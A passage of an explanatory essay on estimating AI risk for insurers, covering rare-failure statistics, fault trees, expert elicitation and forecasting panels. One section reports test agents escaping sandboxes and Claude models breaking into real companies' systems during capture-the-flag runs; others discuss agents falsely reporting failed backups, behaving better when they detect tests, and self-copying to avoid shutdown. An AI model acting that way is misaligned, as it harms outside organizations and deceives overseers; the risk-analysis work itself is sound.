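The Good-Turing estimate turns such surprises into a number. It is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a record contains $N$ incidents, and $n_1$ of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about

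$$P_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Suppose the hosting company has recorded 200 incidents with its agent, and 40 of them are of types seen only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 40/200, or 20%. If someone had seen all but one of the recorded incidents, the missing one would be of a type new to them in 40 of the 200 possible cases.

This 20% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show how often incidents happen. If the 200 incidents happened over one year, the company should at first expect a new type about every nine days. If they happened over ten years, it should at first expect one about every three months. The estimate also doesn't show how severe the new types will be. Most will probably be trivial, and the insurer cares only about the few that could destroy both the data and the backups.

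The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. Sorting by exact cause may produce 40 types with a single case each, while broad headings such as "wrong database" may produce only six, which lowers the estimate to 3%. The company should choose the categories before it counts the incidents.

Selective reporting can bias the estimate in either direction. If staff stop logging half of the 160 familiar incidents but still log every strange one, the estimate rises from 20% to about 33%. If they instead leave out 30 of the 40 strange incidents because no category on the form fits them, it falls to 6%. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had this kind of worry, and also worried that incident records often show that something happened but give too little detail about the AI system involved. Such records are hard to sort into types.

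The formula also assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. When the company gives the agent access to billing in June, new kinds of failure become possible, and the earlier record has no information about them.

### The test environments of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a test agent had broken out of its sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, this prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's live systems. TechSpot reports that the three incidents involved six runs, which is about 1 in 23,500 of the runs reviewed.

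In each case, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in breaking into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had left the internet accessible. The models ran without the public versions' safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it has since signed an agreement for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently.

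People had foreseen much of this. California's 2025 law already listed a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the incidents that could make a risk catastrophic. Testers seal off a network because a model might attack something outside it. The misconfiguration was a human error, and in 1980 Slovic and colleagues listed failing to consider human error among the common ways experts overlook paths to disaster.

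The testers evidently believed there was no connection, since their prompt told the models so. Telling them this made the second part of the failure more likely. A model that finds signs of a real company would have a reason to stop, but it can explain those signs away if it has been told that everything is simulated. The testers' false belief about the network therefore weakened both the sealed environment and the model's own restraint.

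A panel could have included both barriers in its fault tree and still badly underestimated the risk by leaving out the link between them. Suppose it put the chance of an accidental connection at 1 in 1,000 runs, and the chance that a connected model would attack a real company at 1 in 100. If the two were independent, an attack would happen in 1 run in 100,000. But if the prompt raises the second probability to 1 in 2, the figure is 1 in 2,000, or 50 times as high. Slovic and colleagues give an older example from the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.

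McKerchar regards the cases as failures of containment that ordinary security practice should prevent. This fits the misconfigured tests, but not a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers there had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A list that contained only "misconfigured connection" would have missed this incident, which had a different cause but much the same outcome.

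The evidence about the models' restraint is limited. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a statement in which Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. Anthropic most wanted to see a model recognize a real target and stop unprompted, and it said this had happened only in the most recent of the cases it was comparing.

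The case also shows that incident counts can be misleading. Until Anthropic searched its logs, a public database would have contained no case of Claude breaking into a real company during a test, although the logs already contained such runs. A Good-Turing estimate from that database would have depended on what people had looked for.

### Reading a total as a lower bound

Premise 4 does not hold for the database agent if the experts build their total from a list of causes. They cannot show that the list is nearly complete, and both the car experiment and NASA's data suggest that experts often miss more than they think. A total over listed failure modes is therefore best read as a lower bound. The same is true of scenario models of AI risk, which cover only the scenarios someone chose to include.

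The sum of the listed probabilities is a lower bound only if the estimates are sound. The exaggerated figures for botulism and tornadoes show that estimates for listed items can be too high, and overlapping items get counted twice. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries, so simply adding up the probabilities of all its entries would give too high a total.

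A catch-all estimate for everything else is still useful because it can raise the premium and stop the developer from claiming an implausibly small total. Suppose the listed failure modes add up to 1 in a million and the panel gives "anything else" 1 in 1,000. The total is then almost exactly 1 in 1,000, and further work on the listed modes will barely change it until someone has good evidence for a smaller catch-all. Operation without failures provides some evidence, because a common unknown cause would probably have shown itself, but this evidence accumulates as slowly as it does in testing.

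A catch-all does not describe a specific failure, so the company cannot use it to choose which safeguard to build. It is also a poor basis for comparing two agents, because the panel will give both the same figure unless it has separate evidence about each. A careful developer's agent will then be rated as likely to fail in unforeseen ways as a careless developer's. Seed questions do little to check the figure, since nobody can write one about a failure that nobody has imagined.

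The company can miss fewer failure modes by searching for them more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which analysts work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas where it could do harm. They also work backwards from each harm to the features of the system that could cause it. For the database agent, they would start from a destroyed backup and ask what could have reached it.

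Working backwards from the loss also helps identify protections that work against failures missing from the list. The loss the insurer covers happens only if the live data and all the hosting company's copies are destroyed. If the company keeps one copy offline, where neither the agent nor anyone using its password can reach it, that copy protects against hidden instructions, misread requests and most unforeseen causes. The panel can then focus on the narrower question of how often an offline copy is missing, out of date or unreadable when someone needs it.

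## Breaking an AI failure into steps that experts can judge

A database administrator knows more about how often an offline copy turns out to be unreadable than about how often an AI agent will destroy all of a customer's data. Decomposition uses this knowledge by splitting a failure into steps. Experts estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and a model combines their estimates. If a loss requires four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The experts never have to judge anything rarer than 1 in 10, and the analyst can check their skill at that level with ordinary seed questions.

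Breaking a failure into steps also multiplies errors. If the experts underestimate the probability of each of the four steps by a factor of two, their total is 16 times too low. Long chains can also make a failure look less likely than it is. An expert who never goes above 90% for any step gives a chain of ten steps at most a 35% chance, even if every step is almost certain.

### SaferAI's six steps

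SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published a method of this kind in December 2025. Murray and colleagues developed it on cyberattacks by people who use AI:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, so the analysts keep only the most plausible and important ones.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
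3. Estimate a baseline, the level of risk if attackers had no useful AI, from past incidents and statistics.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit curves to the answers and combine them by simulation.

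The second step rests on a simple product:

$$\text{annual damage}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of smaller steps, such as getting into the network and then moving through it. Finer steps are easier to estimate, but to define them the analyst has to specify particular routes, and so misses others that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall judgment.

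Outside specialists review each baseline. To see whether a reviewer would catch errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

In the last step, the analysts turn each expert's best guess and range into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve confined between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a version that runs from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$ with its peak at $m$, and has the mean

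$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

A curve from 2 to 20 attackers that peaks at 5 therefore has a mean of 7. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value from each curve, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of annual damage. Each round takes all its values from the same expert, which amounts to multiplying each expert's figures first and averaging afterward, the right order for an arithmetic average.

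The curve for quantities fits rare failures poorly. Its 95% quantile can be at most about 3.5 times its median, however skewed the expert's answers are. For the expert who gave 0.05 and 2 deletions a year as her middle and top values, the ratio is 40, so the curve would cut off the part of her range that matters most to the insurer. Murray and colleagues list other curves as a possible extension, including the log-normal, which could fit such a range. They also acknowledge that their method probably understates risks dominated by a few enormous losses. For simplicity, they leave out the usual term for routes to failure that nobody has modelled.

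### From hacking puzzles to malware

The clearest experiment on the fifth step covers only one stage of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to imagine that a criminal group had tricked its way into a large company with targeted emails, and to estimate the chance that the group would then succeed in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

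The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. For each one, they had to assume it was the hardest task the group's AI model could reliably solve, and that no safeguard kept the group from using the model's full abilities. The measure of difficulty was the time the fastest human team had needed to solve the task.

Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end. The analysis excluded two who had misread the question. The table shows the final estimates of the five people who answered for every task, and their average. The five had worked in two separate groups.

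| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarize this as a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. But nobody gave an answer near 58% for the hardest task. Group A thought that such a model would greatly help the many criminals who have limited skills. Group B thought that the puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems at once.

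Discussion reduced the differences within each group but widened the gap between the groups. For the four-hour task, Group A's first answers were 55%, 40% and 60%, and Group B's were 35% and 32%. After the discussions, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The five final answers are therefore more like two independent opinions than five, and a single discussion with everyone present might have produced quite different numbers.

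Later events lend some support to Group A. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in a data extortion campaign against 17 organizations in one month. The agent also developed malware designed to avoid detection. Such a case shows that an attacker with limited skills can succeed, but not how often, because failed attempts rarely become public.

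Murray and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiment. The experts had only 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The scenario did not specify how well the company defended itself or how much time the criminals had, so the experts made different assumptions. Harder tasks also weren't always more relevant. One expert lowered an estimate for the two-hour task because it seemed more tedious than creative. Murray and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks of this kind won't help, and recommend studies that compare how people perform with and without an AI model.

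### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. A single scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert, followed by a second round. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts.

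According to the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven scenarios, and AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise it further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The explanation the language models generated was that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down. But part of the drop came from the models' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 0 to 60 with a peak at 10, and the estimate with AI runs from 5 to 19 with a peak at 12. The best guess rises, but the mean falls from 16.7 to 12. A reader who saw only the totals would think that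 AI had made the attack less dangerous.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually give wider ranges, to allow for the chance that they are the ones who are wrong, but these experts didn't do so consistently. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was only 0.08. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they offer as a way for experts to find out where they disagree.

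### When the steps share a cause

A chain is a simple product only if the experts' estimates for each step take the earlier steps into account. Suppose four safeguards protect the customer's data and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker holds the administrator's password. With the password, the attacker gets past each safeguard 90% of the time. Without it, each fails about 1% of the time. Every safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average, since

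$$0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.011\approx 0.10$$

but the chance that all four fail is

$$0.1\times 0.9^4+0.9\times 0.011^4\approx 6.6\%$$

This is more than 600 times the figure for independent safeguards. Even if an expert is perfectly calibrated on each safeguard separately, the insurer could still set its premium far too low.

One remedy is to ask experts how likely each safeguard is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed. In the example, the second safeguard fails 81% of the time when the first has failed, and the third and fourth each fail about 90% of the time when all the earlier ones have. Multiplying 10% by those three figures gives 6.6% again. In the cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of each step given success in the one before. If experts took that literally and ignored the steps before that one, they would arrive at 5.3% in the example, which is much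 closer to 6.6% than 1 in 10,000 is. Each estimate in the models also assumes a particular level of AI ability, which accounts for one important shared cause. But this approach only works if experts can judge conditional probabilities, which may take a different skill from estimating single quantities.

Jackson and colleagues, in their account of the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling, write that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating every correlation soon becomes impractical, because five quantities have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten quantities have 45.

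A Bayesian network, a more systematic way to represent shared causes, is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows show the influences between them. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the example, a node for the stolen password would have arrows to all four safeguards. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from their effects. If the first safeguard fails, the chance that someone has the password rises from 10% to 90%, and the chance that all four safeguards fail rises from 6.6% to 66%. If the safeguards were independent, the first failure would raise the chance that all four fail from only 0.01% to 0.1%.

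Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose such networks for deciding when an AI model has crossed a threshold of unacceptable cyber risk. They treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations, which real data can then outweigh. If an expert thinks the agent obeys 10% of hidden instructions and the analyst treats this as 20 observations, it counts as two obeyed instructions out of 20. If the agent then obeys three of 80 planted instructions in tests, the combined estimate is five in 100, or 5%.

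They suggest setting the weight by how confident the expert is, but most experts are overconfident, so scores on seed questions would be a better guide. The tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no node with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Finally, a network leaves out any shared cause that nobody thought to draw.

### Settling for orders of magnitude

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can estimate precise probabilities for novel AI failures, because a neural network, unlike a power grid, has no separate parts with known failure rates. They therefore have assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands that can span a factor of ten. They would rather cover many risks roughly than a few in detail.

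This is a sensible way to decide which failures deserve a full elicitation, but it helps little in setting a premium. If the agent's annual chance of destroying a customer's data is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss on a $10 million claim is between $10,000 and $100,000. Bands also widen when analysts multiply them. If each of three steps has a band spanning a factor of ten, the product spans a factor of 1,000.

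Workshop participants were also sceptical of adding detail that the data can't support, and many expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. This would help the hosting company choose between an offline copy and a stricter approval rule. The insurer would still need to know how large the risk is, and two models that assume independence could give similar estimates that are both far too low.

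### When the system itself fails

These studies are mostly about people who misuse AI. When an agent deletes data by mistake, there are no attackers, so the number of tasks replaces the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no real equivalent of a baseline world without AI. For deletions, though, the insurer could use the error rate of human administrators as the baseline.

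The most useful difference is that the company can test the database agent and measure how often it makes a particular mistake. A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do, but experts have to guess how criminals would use that ability. The table follows one failure mode, confusing two databases with similar names, over a year in which the agent performs a million tasks.

| Step | Chance | Expected cases a year | Main source |
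|---|---|---|---|
| A task involves two databases with similar names | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | Logs |
| The agent asks to delete the wrong one | 1 in 100 | 20 | Test runs |
| A human reviewer approves the request | 1 in 2 | 10 | Staged reviews |
| The backups are lost too | 1 in 500 | 0.02 | Experts, helped by recovery drills |

The result is about a 2% chance of a complete loss each year from this cause. About 2,500 test runs with similar names would produce around 25 wrong requests, enough to estimate that step to within roughly 40%. Testing the whole chain directly would take many millions of runs. The intermediate figures can also be checked against the logs. If the logs show 30 deletions of live data from mixed-up names instead of ten, one of the first three estimates is wrong.

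The tests have to preserve the links between steps. An agent that has confused two databases will probably describe its request as the deletion of a test copy, and a reviewer is more likely to approve that than an obviously dangerous command. The company should therefore show reviewers the requests the agent wrote in its failed runs. If it uses bad requests written by its own staff, it may find that reviewers approve one in ten, when they would approve one in two of the agent's.

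Deception is harder to test. Suppose the risk is that a backup job fails and the agent tells the customer it succeeded. Testers can make thousands of jobs fail on purpose and count the false reports, but an agent that recognizes a test may be more honest than usual. If the measured rate is 1 in 10,000, and experts see a 5% chance that the real rate is 1 in 100, the average is about 6 in 10,000. Most of that average comes from the 5% chance that the test missed the real rate. Murray and colleagues expect the same problem in AI risk models generally: if tests fail to reveal what a model can do, all the estimates that rely on them will be too low at the same time, and this possibility could matter more than any other input.

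### Extrapolating from many sampled outputs

Some steps are too rare to appear even in targeted tests, but testers may be able to estimate the probability of a failure without seeing one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so testers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular command in response to a particular prompt. They can then study how the highest probability they find rises as they sample more prompts and extrapolate from that trend, much as engineers estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

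Suppose testers calculate the chance of a destructive command for each of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The highest chance in a typical batch of 100 prompts is 1 in 10 billion. In a typical batch of 1,000 it is 1 in 100 million, and among all 10,000 it is 1 in a million. Each tenfold increase in prompts raises the highest chance a hundredfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in a year of a million tasks will have about a 1 in 100 chance of producing the command.

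The pattern means that the share of prompts with a chance above $x$ is about $\sqrt{c/x}$, where $c=10^{-14}$. If no prompt ever has a chance above $x_{\max}$, the expected number of destructive commands in $N$ tasks is

$$N\int_0^{x_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{c}{x}}\,dx=2N\sqrt{c\,x_{\max}}$$

If the chance that a prompt produces a destructive command levels off at 1 in 100, the chance of at least one such command in a million tasks is about 2%. If the chance per prompt keeps rising until some very rare prompts produce the command every time, the figure is 18%. Scaling up the average of the tested prompts would give only about 1 in 6,000, because the sample is too small to contain the prompts that cause most of the risk.

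For this calculation, testers have to specify the dangerous output in advance, which is easy for one command but difficult for a series of harmless-looking actions that together cause a deletion. As with ordinary testing, the result holds only if the prompts resemble real use and no attacker is searching for the worst one.

The experts still have to judge whether the pattern levels off, how next year's customers will differ from the test prompts, and whether the cause of the command would also defeat the backups. They can discuss the first two using data. For the third, they may have only a few recovery drills, and their answer can change the total by a factor of hundreds.

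## What panels have said about AI risks

Several panels have estimated the probability of AI harms, mostly on a far larger scale than one customer's lost data. Their answers take the form the insurer wants, a percentage with a date attached. The percentages are hard to compare, though, because the panels answered different questions and their organizers pooled the answers in different ways.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

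For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI-designed weapons. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, participants saw one another's anonymous reasons as well as the usual summary of answers.

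Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a global loss of privacy. Participants answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues then took the arithmetic mean of the answers.

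The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
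| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with mitigations, no average fell below 5%. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

The headline on the website for MIT's study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". Saeri and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they describe the figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. But they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, an argument that requires the figures to be roughly right.

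### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel called LEAP every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced LEAP, describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, and reports a median for each group.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Respondents most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

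A separate question concerned an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI develops up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get one overall figure from this table, a reader needs a probability for each scenario. An earlier LEAP report presented one result as the experts' probability of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panelists had answered a different question. They had predicted what percentage of LEAP members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. If everyone thought that rapid progress had a 30% chance and that nearly all members would recognize it if it came, their median prediction of that percentage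 would be close to zero. The LEAP team corrected the wording.

### The study of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had a narrower subject. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

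They then estimated the same risk assuming AI had reached certain abilities. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work.

The study also covered safeguards. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This comparison is more useful to a government than a single probability of disaster because it indicates how much particular measures might achieve.

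### Do the panels agree?

LEAP's experts also said when the smaller event would happen if it happened at all, and gave a one in four chance that it would be by 2031. Their medians therefore imply

$$0.62\times 0.25\approx 15\%$$

by 2031. (This is approximate, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products.) The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to a single kind of risk, over a slightly shorter period. Yet any disaster that kills a million people also kills 50, and the financial threshold is the same in both studies. For deaths and money, then, the Delphi catastrophe should be the less likely of the two.

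Part of the explanation is that the Delphi definition also includes harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars. An expert who expects AI to entrench authoritarian rule could assign power centralization a probability of 18% without expecting any deaths.

The Delphi experts also judged total harm over five years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) obscures this difference by calling the Delphi outcome "an event". On the Delphi scale, many small losses can add up to a catastrophe. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panelist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. The panelist noted that 200 graphic designers who each lost a year's pay of $50,000 would together lose more than a million dollars. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion,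 enough to reach the catastrophic level even if society as a whole gained. Cybercrime could also reach that level without any single disaster. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and at that rate losses would total about $105 billion over five years. Whether an expert counts this as an AI catastrophe would then depend on how much of the loss they attribute to AI.

The two estimates are also for different scenarios. LEAP's 62% is not conditional on any policy, while the Delphi panel's 21.5% is conditional on no new measures against AI risks. The Delphi panel's estimate with mitigations is 12%, so its unconditional estimate would probably lie between 12% and 21.5%.

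The 24 probabilities add up to about 250%, using the five averages in the table and the lowest values consistent with the published ranges for the rest. Taken literally, this means the panel expected at least two and a half of the 24 risks to reach the catastrophic level by 2030. Overlap between the risks explains how the total can be so high, since one AI-designed pandemic could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. But that chance cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so overlap can't explain why a single risk gets more than LEAP's 15%.

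The difference between averages and medians could explain that. Suppose seven of ten experts say 5% and three say 60%. Their median is 5%, but their average is 21.5%, the same as the Delphi figure. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so some effect of this kind is likely. Computing the medians from their published data would show how large it is.

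#### What the wording does not explain

These explanations fit weapons and cyberattacks least well, because the worst effects of such attacks would mostly be deaths and damage. As a rough check, even the higher rate in the biorisk study, 1.5% a year, implies only about a 7% chance of a human-caused epidemic in five years, and that study's threshold was a tenth as many deaths as the Delphi panel's. Most of the Delphi panel's 21%, or even of its 12% with mitigations, would therefore have to come from cyberattacks, other weapons or a minority of very high answers.

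The Delphi panel was probably more worried than other experts to begin with. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% took part, and others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more concerned, especially about their own fields. The answer form may also have raised the average probability given to catastrophe. Someone who had no idea and split 100 points evenly among the five levels would give catastrophe 20%.

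Vasco Grilo raised another objection in a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, which announced the Delphi study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they would barely change, AI may not have added to the risks, and may be associated with them only because people now use it for almost everything. The Delphi experts did not estimate the total risk, so their answers can't settle this. LEAP's experts did, for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. That suggests they think AI adds to the risk, though some panelists objected that AI is becoming too involved in every other cause to separate.

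Much of the apparent conflict between the panels therefore comes from differences in definitions and averaging, and some probably comes from who took part. An official who quoted the 21.5% and the 15% side by side would be comparing different kinds of event and different groups of people.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts with different views talk at length to see whether this would settle the part of their disagreement that came from misunderstanding. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

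Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed even these changes to something other than the project's arguments. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little, as the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

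The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for some severe outcome such as extinction or a major fall in population. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

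No pooling rule can combine two such groups into one credible panel. The arithmetic average of their final medians is 10%, while the geometric average of the odds gives a probability of 1.7%. Either figure would be different if the organizers had invited a few more people from one side.

The two groups also disagreed about evidence, which may matter more to an insurer with a twelve-month policy than their disagreement about 2100. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A panel on the database agent could split in the same way over a failure that someone has described but nobody has observed.

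### How the forecasts have turned out

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
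| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one independent result than to four. On other questions, the experts were too optimistic about technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

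An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and that the superforecasters did so by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

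AI has also moved faster than LEAP's experts expected in at least two cases. One involves the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of these problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that its AI agents had found to the problem on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. One event that was given a 20% chance is not much evidence of bad calibration, but it happened more than three years before the first deadline.

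In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the best AI model completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four-fifths of the way to the median forecast (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

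#### Errors in the other direction

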